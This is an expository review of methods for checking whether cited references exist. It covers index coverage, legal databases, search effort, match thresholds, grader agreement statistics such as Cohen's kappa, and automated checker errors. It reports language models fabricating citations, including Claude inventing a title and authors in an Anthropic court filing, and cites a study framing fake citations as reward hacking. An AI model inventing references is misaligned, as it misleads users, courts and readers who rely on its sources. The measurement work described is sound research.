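When Google Scholar finds a reference that it cannot match to a document, it may create an entry marked "[CITATION]", which has no abstract and usually no link to a text. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that such an entry can represent a real work that exists only in print or is behind a paywall that Google Scholar cannot get past. It can also result from a typing error as small as a wrong initial. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create these entries, so a print-only work may appear only in Google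 Scholar.

The same mechanism also creates records for invented works. Tay examined a "[CITATION]" entry for a nonexistent paper that 43 works had cited. Some of those works were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which suggests that people created the reference by mistake, though Tay is not sure the dates are right. A grader will miss some fabrications by accepting every "[CITATION]" entry as proof of existence, but will grade some real print works as fabricated by rejecting them all. A citation to a work in a book from 1975 is better evidence, because it at least rules out a language model as the inventor.

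### Court decisions

Lawyers in the United States often use two commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, to find court decisions. In *Missing Decisions*, McAlister (2021) compared their contents with the federal appeals courts' own counts of cases decided on the merits (the substance of the dispute). In most circuits, the regional divisions of these courts, at least 25% of such decisions are in neither database. A third database, Bloomberg Law, has similar gaps. According to a response, *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, McAlister calculated the missing share from summary tables and left out one court, the Federal Circuit.

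If a search misses a quarter of real decisions and 20% of the citations are fabricated, a decision the grader cannot find is as likely to be real as fabricated. That estimate would be much too pessimistic for most citations in legal briefs. Most decisions in the courts' counts are unpublished, meaning the court did not select them for the *Federal Reporter*, the printed series of appeals decisions. Lawyers may cite unpublished decisions, but they have more reason to cite published ones.

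Unpublished court decisions are harder to check than published ones because their citations don't give a place in a printed series. The citation "276 F.3d 659" means page 659 of volume 276 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series, so a grader can look there and see which case it is. Lawyers often cite unpublished decisions by a number that Westlaw assigns, such as "2025 WL 574234", which is of little use without a subscription. For these decisions, the court's own docket, its list of cases and filings, is the closest thing to a complete register.

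Even a published decision can fail the check if its citation contains a small error. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, includes an example from a brief written before lawyers had language models. The brief cites *Vela v. City of Houston* as "216 F.3d 659", but the correct volume is 276. The post's classification of hallucinations includes citations that lead to a different case from the one named, so one mistyped digit can make a real case look like a hallucination. An AI agent the researchers tested found more than ten errors in such briefs, including misquotations.

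### What a paywall hides

A paywall on a journal article rarely prevents a grader from confirming that the article exists. The publisher normally shows everyone the title, the authors and often the abstract, and sends the same details to Crossref when it registers the DOI. But the grader cannot check whether the article supports the claim that cites it without paying to read it. Sato's working paper, by contrast, could be free to download and still be very hard to find.

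Tests on legal citations show the same difference. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and asked AI models to find them. GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, caught every citation to a nonexistent case and 97.1% of those in which the case name did not match, but only 18.2% of wrong page references within a case. The researchers attribute this low rate to free databases, which often omit the official page numbers. These figures are sensitivities, so they do not measure how many real cases the model would wrongly flag.

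Paywalls affect existence checks when they block access to the record itself. According to the same post, many court opinions are available only to Westlaw or Lexis subscribers, and some are not available even there. A grader who searches only free databases will find no match for an opinion that a subscriber could find at once.

Some free databases are closed to software. CanLII provides most Canadian court opinions for free, so a person can quickly check whether a cited case exists, but it does not allow automated agents. A checker that records the refusal as "not found" will grade real cases as fabricated. The same error can occur with web links that block automated access. Churilov's rule for package names, which treats a server error as "unknown", would avoid this.

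Real decisions missing from legal databases can also inflate the fabrication rates reported for AI models. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations against the legal databases Westlaw and CourtListener. They reported a hallucination rate of 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If the two databases together lacked 1% of the real decisions the model cited, and the researchers graded all of those as hallucinated, the true rate would be about 5.6%. They also found that newer models cite a broader and less familiar set of cases, which probably makes this error more likely.

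Benchmark labels depend on coverage in the same way. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the paper behind the post, also uses 300 answers in which language models stated what a court had decided. The original labels came from comparing two model outputs, so the researchers checked all 300 answers by hand against Westlaw and corrected the labels where necessary. They confirmed only 42 as free of hallucination. The models had been given each case's citation, so the researchers mainly had to check whether the models described the case correctly, and for that they needed the text of the decision as well as its record.

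### Real works that someone called invented

No well-documented case seems to exist, at least in English-language reporting, of someone publicly condemning an entirely correct citation as invented. Such disputes may leave few traces, since an accused author who has the work can send a copy. In the closest documented cases, the work was real but the reference described it wrongly.

The clearest case arose in a copyright lawsuit. Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO had sued Anthropic over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. In April 2025 Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted an expert report in the company's defence. At a hearing in May, a lawyer for the music companies told the judge, Susan van Keulen, that Chen had cited an academic article that did not exist. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic Expert Accused of Using AI-Fabricated Source* (2025) reports that van Keulen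 asked Anthropic to respond by that Thursday.

Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, responded for Anthropic. Chen had relied on a real article in *The American Statistician* that supported the company's argument. Dukanovic had asked Claude to help write the citation. Claude gave the correct year and a valid link but invented the title and the authors, PYMNTS reports. The firm's manual check missed the errors, according to Fortune (2025), and Dukanovic called them an "honest citation mistake".

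The accusation was right that no article with that title and those authors existed, but the source Chen had relied on was real. Searching for the title and authors could never have succeeded, and Walters and Wilder's rule would class the reference as fabricated. Opening the link and comparing the page with the reference would have revealed the mistake, which is a good reason to try the link before searching for the title.

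In a similar dispute, a party named Hunt cited a court case under the wrong name, with a wrong citation and inaccurate quotations. Hunt was accused of using AI for legal research, denied it, and submitted corrections, which Hunt said did not change the substance of the citation. EDRM's *Hallucination or Old-Fashioned Error?* quotes the court as finding that AI did not appear to be "the culprit", at least according to Hunt's lawyers. The court saw no need to settle that question and allowed the correction.

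The case of Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, is less clear. Critics alleged that her book *The AI Paradox* contained hallucinated references. Dignum denied this and blamed "ordinary editing mistakes", and Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). But the dismissal does not prove that every disputed work exists. To prove that, someone would have to identify the real work behind each reference, as Dukanovic did for Chen's.

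## How hard do graders search, and how much does it change the result?

Tracing a garbled reference to the real work behind it takes time, and a grader who gives up early will grade more real works as fabricated. A reported fabrication rate therefore depends partly on how hard the graders searched, which varies widely between studies.

### Four studies of ChatGPT's references

Walters and Wilder searched thoroughly for the works in their 636 references. They tried Google, several scholarly indexes, a library catalogue and Amazon. If a work still seemed not to exist, they browsed the journal issue that should have contained it and searched the publisher's website before calling it fabricated.

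Wagner and Ertl-Wagner (2024), in *Accuracy of Information and References Using ChatGPT-3*, asked an early version of ChatGPT 88 radiology questions and looked for the 343 references it gave. They found 124 through an internet search. Walters and Wilder describe the other 219 as missing from both PubMed and the open web.

In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers, which contained 115 references. Two researchers independently searched for each reference and reached a consensus by discussion.

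In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six reviews of research on mental disorders (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). They looked for each cited source first in Google Scholar, where their searches included the list of authors and the full title. If that failed, they repeated the process in other databases, and finally checked the journal issue and the publisher's website.

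| Study | References | Sources searched | Stopping rule | Near-matches | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Walters and Wilder | 222 from GPT-3.5, 414 from GPT-4 | Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, PubMed, Scopus, WorldCat, Directory of Open Access Journals, publishers' websites and others | Check the journal issue and publisher's website before a verdict of "fabricated" | Real if title and authors both match or nearly match | 55% and 18% |
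| Wagner and Ertl-Wagner | 343 from early ChatGPT | PubMed and the open web | None given in the abstract | No rule given in the abstract | 64% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 115 from GPT-3.5 | Medline, Google Scholar, Directory of Open Access Journals | None stated | No rule stated, but an existing work with wrong details counts as real | 47% |
| Linardon and colleagues | 176 from GPT-4o | Google Scholar, then Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat | Check the journal issue and publisher's website before a verdict of "fabricated" | Real if title and authors both closely match | 20% |

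The rates in the last column are not comparable, and differences in the searches are only one reason. Even the two studies that should be easiest to compare, which both used GPT-3.5 in the first half of April 2023, asked it for different kinds of sources. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who found a rate of 47%, asked for papers indexed in Medline, the main part of PubMed. Walters and Wilder, who found a rate of 55%, asked for scholarly sources such as articles and books. GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the articles it gave Walters and Wilder but only 23% of the books. Comparing only articles widens the gap between the two studies from 8 percentage points to about 26.

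The fabrication rate also depends on the topic. Linardon and colleagues graded every reference by the same procedure and found that 6% of those on major depression were fabricated, compared with 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller research literature. Their overall rate for GPT-4o (20%) is close to Walters and Wilder's for GPT-4 (18%), but the topics differed, so we can't conclude that the two models invent references equally often.

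A weaker search alone could explain the gap between Walters and Wilder's 55% and Wagner and Ertl-Wagner's 64%. Suppose 55 of every 100 references are fabricated and the search finds only 80% of the real ones. The grader then misses 9 of the 45 real references, counts them as fabricated, and reports a rate of 64%. But Wagner and Ertl-Wagner may have searched better than that, and ChatGPT may invent more references when asked about radiology. We can't tell from the published rates which explanation is right.

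How a grader treats near-matches can change the fabrication rate just as much. Of the 141 references that Linardon and colleagues accepted as real, 22 had an error in the title. A grader who accepted only exact titles would have called those fabricated too, raising the rate from 20% to 32%.

Allowing a verdict besides "verified" and "fabricated" can keep a weak search from raising the fabrication rate. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 55.4% of the models' references were fabricated, meaning that the researchers could not verify them in four indexes even after a manual review. When the researchers accepted only PubMed identifiers as verification, the verifiable share fell from 30.9% to 18.0%, but the fabrication rate stayed at 55.4%, so the references that lost their verification must have received a verdict other than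 "fabricated". If the researchers had counted every unverified reference as fabricated, the narrower search would have raised the rate from 69.1% to 82.0%.

### Checking flagged references by hand

Audits of published papers usually start with software, and people then check what it flags. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) audited 2.2 million citations in papers on AI and computer security. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences. In both audits, as in two others described earlier, the closer check cleared most of what had been flagged.

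| Audit | Candidates for the closer check | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 | 29% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 | 10% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 references | 30 | 6% |
| İlter | 326 references | 13 | 4% |

Xu and colleagues probably confirmed a larger share because their software had already searched harder. It tried DBLP (an index of computer science), Google Scholar and the general web. If none had a match, a language model reread the reference in case the software had misread the title. About 0.1% of citations remained unmatched, whereas İlter's first pass sent 3.6% of references on to the next stage. The hand check still took 16 people about a month, with each person checking roughly 160 references.

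In *Testing Our Foundations*, harder searching explains only part of the drop from 464 candidates to 30. For 225 of the candidates, the title matched a real paper in the ACM's digital library but the authors did not, usually because the reference had left one out. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if it contained verifiably false information, so an omission did not count, and more searching would not have changed that.

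The other 239 candidates do show the effect of searching. They came from a group of 904 references to computing-education venues that had matched nothing in the ACM's records. A single search of Semantic Scholar matched 665 of them. The researchers then looked for each of the remaining 239 by hand, and whenever they found no credible record, a second reviewer searched again through databases, publishers' pages, DOIs and the web.

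The researchers finally called 30 references hallucinated. Of these, 13 matched no publication and 17 attached false details to a real title. All 13 probably came from the 239 references that had failed two automated searches, which would mean that only about 5% of those 239 were entirely invented. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the researchers didn't count a reference that nobody could find unless something in it was also verifiably false.

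Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper as soon as they confirmed one fabricated reference in it. This saved effort, but they can report only that 1.65% of papers contained a fabricated reference, not what share of references were fabricated. If a reference resembled a real paper, they counted it as fabricated only if at least two key details, such as the title and the authors, were wrong.

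### Searching again or narrowing the question

Zhao and colleagues searched for 111 million references and failed to match 4.9% of them, or about 5.4 million. They then lowered the unmatched share to 2.33% with a step that involved no searching, and to 1.54% with a step that did.

In the first step, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) picked out entries that were probably not academic references, such as news articles, and the researchers excluded them. This lowered the share from 4.9% to 2.33% without showing that any of the excluded sources exist, so some may be invented.

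In the second step, the researchers extracted the titles again from the remaining entries and repeated the search in the same index. The unmatched share fell from 2.33% to 1.54%, so about a third of these entries had a matching record that the software had missed because it was searching for the wrong title. The two steps together lowered the unmatched share by 3.36 percentage points. About three-quarters of that drop came from narrowing the question and a quarter from searching better.

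Finally, the researchers looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar. The main text doesn't give the percentage that remained. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a clear match or if several papers consistently cited a work with the same title. The second rule can let through an invented reference that several authors have copied, like the nonexistent paper with 43 citations that Tay examined. Zhao and colleagues themselves found a growing number of references that lead to no real publication but appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. A harder search can therefore reduce false positives but also cause graders to miss some additional fabrications.

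### How close a match has to be

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models against Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Software scored each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The main results count only references scoring 80 or more as real, which makes 41.7% of them hallucinated. If scores from 65 to 79 also count as real, the rate for the same references and indexes drops to 17.4%. For GPT-4o-mini, it drops from 45.3% to 16.7%.

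Naser also had a language model search the web for a sample of 75 references from each band of scores. It judged 71 of the 75 references that scored 65 to 79 to be real, along with 8 of the 75 that scored below 65. If those shares hold for the whole set, about 17% of the references were fabricated. This check suggests that the main rates, which Naser calls "conservative", are more than double the true rates. The samples are small and a language model did the judging, so the 17% is only a rough estimate.

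The scoring can also be too lenient. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors gets 80 points and counts as real, although Walters and Wilder would have called it fabricated.

### What ordinary annotators missed

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary searching with searching that had no time limit, though for factual statements instead of citations. Annotators checked 185,445 claims against Wikipedia and marked each one as supported, refuted or "NotEnoughInfo". For the first two verdicts, they also recorded the sentences that served as evidence. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

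For 1% of the claims, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could count as evidence. The ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the sentences that the experts found, though 95.42% of the sentences they chose were also in the experts' set.

Thorne and colleagues checked 227 claims themselves and found only four with the wrong verdict, so the 28% is not the share of verdicts that were wrong. Most of the large gaps came from claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, mainly from lists of Kumar's films, although one of those sentences is enough to support the claim. The experts were also more skilled and were told to find everything, so the extra time was not the only difference.

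"NotEnoughInfo" is the verdict most like a failed citation search. Annotators were supposed to give it only if nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, which is hard to establish in three minutes. But the comparison with the experts counts evidence sentences, so it doesn't show how often a longer search would have overturned this verdict.

For citations, too, one good record proves that a work exists, so a hurried grader is much more likely to miss an obscure report than a famous article.

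### Why three indexes may be little better than one

Suppose three indexes each miss 20% of real works. If they miss works independently, 0.8% of real works (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) will be missing from all three. Three failed searches would then be very strong evidence that a work does not exist.

But indexes copy from one another. OpenAlex, for example, takes many of its records from Crossref, so a work missing from Crossref is more likely to be missing from OpenAlex too. Suppose the second index has only 10% of the works the first lacks, and the third has only 10% of those still missing. All three then miss 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 16.2% of real works, about twenty times as many as if their gaps were independent.

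The same problem can arise even if no index copies another, because some kinds of work are hard to find in any index. Suppose 250 of 1,000 real works are reports and the rest are articles. Each index has every article but misses 80% of the reports, so it misses 200 works, or 20% of the total, as before. Even if the indexes miss reports independently, all three will miss 128 of them.

| Indexes searched | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if they copy one another | Missed by all, if only reports are hard to find |
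|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 180 | 160 |
| 3 | 8 | 162 | 128 |

*Invented figures, per 1,000 real works.*

Now add 250 fabricated references to the 1,000 real ones, so that the base rate of fabrication is 20%, and assume that no search ever finds a fabricated one. By Bayes' rule, a reference missing from all three indexes has a 97% chance of being fabricated if the indexes are independent, but only 61% if they copy one another and 66% if only reports are hard to find. The chance is already 56% when a reference is missing from the first index, so the other two searches add little in the last two cases.

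A wrong search term, like the translated title of Sato's working paper, fails in every index. Zhao and colleagues matched a third of the remaining entries after extracting the titles again. Those entries had this problem, so rechecking the reference helped more than searching a tenth index would have.

Graders should therefore test the whole procedure on works known to exist, rather than multiply the miss rates of separate indexes. It also helps to choose sources that get their records in different ways, such as a scholarly index, a library catalogue and the publisher's own website.

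### When some references get a longer search than others

Walters and Wilder made their final check only on works that already seemed fabricated, and the closer check in the audits of published papers was also limited to flagged items. This saves a great deal of time, but it only lets graders clear real works that they wrongly flagged. They won't catch fabricated works that they accepted after the first search.

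Suppose 200 of 1,000 references are fabricated. In the first search, the grader wrongly accepts 20 of these and wrongly flags 80 real ones, which gives 260 flagged references and a fabrication rate of 26%. A perfect second search of the flagged references clears the 80 real ones and leaves 180, so the reported rate falls to 18%. This is below the true rate of 20%, and more work on the flagged references can't correct it because the 20 missed fabrications are not among them.

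In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a language model with web access re-examined the 31,980 citations that a first automated check had called fabricated or unverifiable. It did not re-examine any that the first check had accepted as real. The researchers had validated this shortcut on earlier data, but they report that it "fails on this corpus". When the second search couldn't settle a citation, they kept the first verdict, so some citations count as fabricated although the second search left them unresolved.

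A grader can measure missed fabrications by also checking a sample of accepted references. Naser used a language model to check 75 references with scores of 80 or more, and it classified them all as real. With a sample of this size, the share of fabrications among accepted references could still be as high as about 4%.

Graders may also search less for references that look implausible. Suppose a short search finds 80% of real works and a long one finds 98%, and a grader does the long search only for references that seem plausible. Some real works look odd because the journal is obscure or the title is an awkward translation, and these works need the longest search. With only a short search, they would be graded as fabricated ten times as often as other real works (20% against 2%).

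The same thing can happen to a model with a bad reputation. Suppose two models each fabricate 20% of their references, and the grader makes the short search for the model it distrusts and the long search for the other. The reported rates will be 36% for the distrusted model and 21.6% for the other. The difference comes entirely from the unequal searches, but it would seem to confirm the grader's suspicion.

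Someone judging a single reference can still reasonably assume a higher base rate of fabrication if other citations in the same paper have been flagged. Sakai and colleagues found a fabricated reference in only 5% of the papers in which their software had flagged one citation, but in 61% of those in which it had flagged four. But if the aim is to measure how often papers or models fabricate references, spending less time searching for the ones that look suspicious biases the result toward what the grader expected.

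A fixed procedure reduces this risk. Walters and Wilder made the same final check on every apparent fabrication, whether it came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Linardon and colleagues did so for every topic. But neither team reports how long its graders spent on each reference, and Walters and Wilder do not say whether their graders knew which model had produced it.

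## How far do human graders agree?

Even with a fixed procedure, graders have to choose search terms and decide whether a similar record is the cited work. To measure how much the verdict depends on the grader, researchers can have two people grade the same references independently and count how often they agree.

### Which studies measured agreement

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, two raters checked 300 references on neurological intensive care from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 and agreed on 286 (95.3%). The study found that 85 references (28.3%) matched no existing publication. The 14 disputed references could have changed that rate by at most 4.7 percentage points. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, an early study of ChatGPT, five researchers independently checked 178 references and agreed almost completely.

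The two reviewers in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* agreed less often. They sorted the models' references into five categories: verifiable, partly verifiable, fabricated, a general mention of a guideline, and no reference at all. They agreed on 80.9% of 157 records and disagreed on about 30, more than the 22 references the study finally classed as fabricated. The main table gives only the final verdicts, so it doesn't show how many references moved into or out of "fabricated" when the reviewers resolved their disagreements.

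Ten other studies give no agreement figure for their verdicts on references. In five of them, only one person graded each reference. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* used one periodontology specialist, and *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* used one public health nurse. İlter's audit and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* also used one grader each. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* had more than one grader, but each checked only the citations in answers they had generated.

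*Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* (Suppadungsuk, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2023) classifies 31% of 610 references as fabricated but does not report how many people checked them.

Two further studies describe reliability checks that are easy to mistake for agreement between graders on whether a reference exists. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, used two independent reviewers, and a third to settle differences, only to choose the 11 systematic reviews on which they based their questions. They mention no second grader for the 362 references the chatbots produced. Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the seven items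 in their score (title, DOI, authors and so on) tend to be wrong together, so a single grader could produce a high alpha.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, two coders divided 828 records between them, so each record got one verdict. The second reviewer checked only the references that the first search had failed to find.

Sakai and colleagues did all their hand checks themselves and report no agreement figure. Their software extracted about 742,000 citations and flagged 4,104 of them, in 2,950 papers. From 2024 to 2025, the number of flagged papers rose from 1,035 to 1,915, while the number with a confirmed fabrication rose from 20 to 275. The share of flagged papers they confirmed therefore rose from 1.9% to 14.4%, so most of the increase came from the hand checks. Graders who expected more fabrications in 2025 might have become stricter without noticing, but it is hard to believe that this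 explains a sevenfold difference, especially as their rule was to trust the paper in doubtful cases. They also published one fabricated reference from each of the 295 confirmed papers, so outsiders can regrade those but can't use the list to check for fabrications missed in the 2,655 papers they cleared.

These thirteen studies are not a random sample, so we can't use three in thirteen to estimate how often researchers measure agreement. But several of the best-known fabrication rates rest on verdicts that nobody repeated independently.

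### Cohen's kappa

Two graders who accept almost everything will agree on almost everything, even if they choose the few references they flag at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two graders. Both were about 0.96 for the five researchers in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*.

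Suppose two graders check 1,000 references. Both flag the same 5, each flags another 5 that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 985.

| | Second grader flags | Second grader accepts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First grader flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First grader accepts | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

They agree on 990 of 1,000 references, so the observed agreement is 99%. Each grader flags 1% of references. If they did so at random, both would flag a given reference with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and both would accept it with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The expected agreement is therefore 98.02%, and

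kappa = (0.9900 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.0098 / 0.0198 ≈ 0.49.

The 99% agreement comes almost entirely from ordinary references that nobody would have doubted. Of the 15 references that at least one grader flagged, both graders flagged only five. If a conference rejected papers based on one grader's judgment, half of those rejections would not have happened with the other grader.

With the same ten disagreements but about half the references flagged, the expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.98. A kappa from a study of chatbot answers, where fabrication is common, therefore doesn't show how reliable graders would be in an audit of published papers, where it is rare. Suppose both graders catch 90% of fabricated references, accept 99% of real ones and make their mistakes independently. If 28% of the references are fabricated, the graders agree on 93.5% of them all and kappa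 is 0.83. If only 0.5% are fabricated, the same error rates produce 97.9% agreement but a kappa of only 0.28.

Kappa also depends on what raters are asked to judge. The neurological study reports a kappa of 0.91, which is what the formula gives if the raters were judging whether a reference had any error (55% did). The same raw agreement on whether the work existed would give about 0.89. The difference is small, but the published figure probably doesn't measure agreement on existence. The hypospadias study's kappa of 0.70 covers all five of its categories, so it includes disagreements over whether a real reference was fully or only partly verifiable.

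For comparison, *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) had annotators judge how papers misrepresent the real works they cite. Kappa was 0.76 on one sample of 15 citations and 0.63 on another of 49. Whether a source exists ought to be easier to judge, and two of the three studies above did report higher figures, but the samples are small and the base rates differ. Publishing the full table of both graders' verdicts would be more informative, because readers could calculate any of these statistics from it.

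### Why graders disagree

Sometimes one grader finds the work and the other doesn't, perhaps because the second used a worse search term, skipped an index or can't read the language. In *Testing Our Foundations*, the most common cause of an apparent error was the ACM's own data. In 229 of the 828 records, the reference was correct in the published PDF but garbled in the data file. For example, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". A grader who checked only the data file would have recorded an error that a grader who checked the PDF would not.

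The reviewers in the hypospadias study handled disputes by searching again in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and CNKI. A vote would be the wrong way to resolve this kind of dispute, because if two graders find nothing and a third produces the article, the article exists.

More searching doesn't help if both graders have found the same close match but disagree about whether it is the work cited. Chelli and colleagues tried to limit such disputes by counting a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year are wrong. But if a reference misspells the first author's name and gives the year of the preprint instead of the journal article, a strict grader would count two errors and a lenient one none. Graders need a more detailed rule, preferably written before they start.

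*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) shows how much a few unclear rules can reduce agreement between graders, though one of its two graders was a language model. A person regraded 521 parts of references, such as titles and DOIs, that the model had already graded. The two agreed on 80.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. Many disagreements were about different versions of the same work, which the person counted as a partial match and the model did not. Excluding the publication type field raised kappa to 0.77, and excluding the DOI field as well raised it to 0.84.

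Graders can also agree on everything they found and still give different verdicts, because one records "unresolved" where the other records "fabricated". The hypospadias study settled this by coding every article that the reviewers could not retrieve as fabricated. It describes this as applying the scheme "conservatively", but the rule lowers the risk of trusting a false reference by raising the risk of a false accusation. The scabies study defines hallucinated references as "fabricated or unverifiable", and the periodontology study puts inaccessible works in the same category as fabricated ones. Merging the categories raises agreement between graders but doesn't make them any more certain that the work doesn't exist.

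If researchers decide by vote, the number of votes they require matters a great deal. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) combined the verdicts of twelve language models in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for citation checkers. When a flag from any one model was enough, the combined verdict caught 99.5% of the hallucinated references but also flagged 88.1% of the correct ones. Requiring seven flags lowered these figures to 77.9% and 19.1%, and requiring eleven lowered them to 49.5% and 4.7%. Human graders may make fewer errors, but they face the same trade-off when they set the number of votes needed to call a reference fabricated.

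### Shared blind spots

Two graders who use the same index will fail to find the same real works. Suppose 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated, the index lacks 20 of the 990 real works, and both graders search only that index and flag whatever is missing. They flag the same 30 references, so they agree on every reference and kappa is 1. But 20 of the 30 flagged references are real, and the graders report a fabrication rate of 3% when the true rate is 1%.

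Kim and colleagues found errors of this sort among language models. While building the benchmark, they had labelled some real papers as hallucinated and later corrected the labels. They then gave three models 52 of these papers, unlabelled and mixed with 80 hallucinated references from real incidents. The majority verdict was right for 78 of the 80 hallucinated references but only 17 of the 52 real papers, so a panel of these three models would have repeated most of the original mistakes.

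The test was hard because the real papers had already fooled somebody, and because Kim and colleagues counted "uncertain" as "hallucinated". The three models also disagreed often, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, so adding two more graders lowered accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not measure agreement among people, and they warn that this test can't replace measuring it.

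Graders can also agree with each other and still miss a fabrication. Google Scholar lists "Distraction-based attack prompts" as a paper at ACL 2024, but Sakai and colleagues found that no such paper exists. Two graders who trusted Google Scholar would both have accepted it as real.

Legal citations can lead graders to a similar mistake, because a case name can be real while the volume and page number belong to another case. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the automated judge checked legal citations less than academic ones but accepted more of them (57% versus 34%). The researchers suspect that it often confirmed only the case name. Two human graders who did the same would readily agree with each other, even if the rest of the citation was wrong.

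A second grader is more useful if they search different sources from the first. The two will probably agree less often, but the extra disagreements will help identify references that need another look.

### Graders who know which model wrote the reference

If both graders expect a particular model to invent references, they may both stop searching for its references too early, and their agreement will not reveal the bias. A fixed scoring rule leaves less room for leniency over details but does not stop a grader from ending the search early. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, for example, gives a reference one penalty point for each error in its title, authors, journal, year or DOI.

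Researchers can also hide the model's name from the graders, but this may not be enough, because models cite in recognisable ways. In the hypospadias study, all 47 of OpenEvidence's references were verifiable, whereas 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 were general mentions of guidelines. A grader who had seen a few references from each model could probably guess which model produced the others. Researchers can reduce this problem by shuffling the references and putting them all into one format, though vague references would still be recognisable.

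None of these studies seems to have graded the same references both with and without the model's name, so the size of the effect is unknown. A simple experiment could measure it by giving half the graders the correct names and the other half swapped ones, then comparing the verdicts.

### Graders who get help from a language model

A person who sees a model's verdict before searching may simply accept it, which would inflate the apparent agreement between them. To avoid this, the annotator in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* labelled references without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. The researchers concede that "blindness is not independence", since there was only one annotator. They had planned to use two annotators and require a kappa of at least 0.7, but only for one category of verdict, which the automated judge never assigned. They suggest having a second person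 relabel the same samples.

In the study of BibTeX references, the model chose a harsher label in 44 cases where the person saw a partial match, and the reverse happened only once. A person who deferred to the model would therefore have made the references look worse. But replacing the model's labels with the person's in the sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, so most of the disputes were about how wrong a detail was, not whether it was wrong. The study did not test whether people change their verdicts after seeing the model's.

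A model can also help without suggesting a verdict. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a small language model split each reference into authors, title, venue, year and DOI so that software could look for a match. The people who then checked the references by hand used the original text, so they could notice if the model had split it wrongly.

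## What do automated checkers get wrong?

An automated checker goes through several steps between the document and the verdict, and each step can make a real work look invented or let an invented one through. When software alone gives the verdict, nobody goes back to the original text, so a reference that the software split wrongly can be counted as a fabrication.

### From the PDF to the verdict

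The checker first has to find the references. A PDF records where each character sits on the page, and software that turns this back into text can lose spaces, join lines that don't belong together or mistake part of a table for a reference. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared extraction methods on 2,201 arXiv papers. One method read the papers' own bibliography files, and another extracted references from PDFs converted to plain text. Together the two produced 118,125 different references, of which only 100,875 (85%) were in both sets. That is good enough for following a trend over time, which is what Zhao and colleagues wanted, but it is a problem for anyone looking for individual fabrications, which may be as rare as one reference in 700.

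The checker then splits each reference into authors, title, journal and so on. If it mistakes the journal's name for the article's title, it will search for an article called "Journal of Applied Ecology" and probably not find one. Some references have no title to extract. Zhao and colleagues excluded 18.2% of their references for this reason, so their rates do not cover references without titles.

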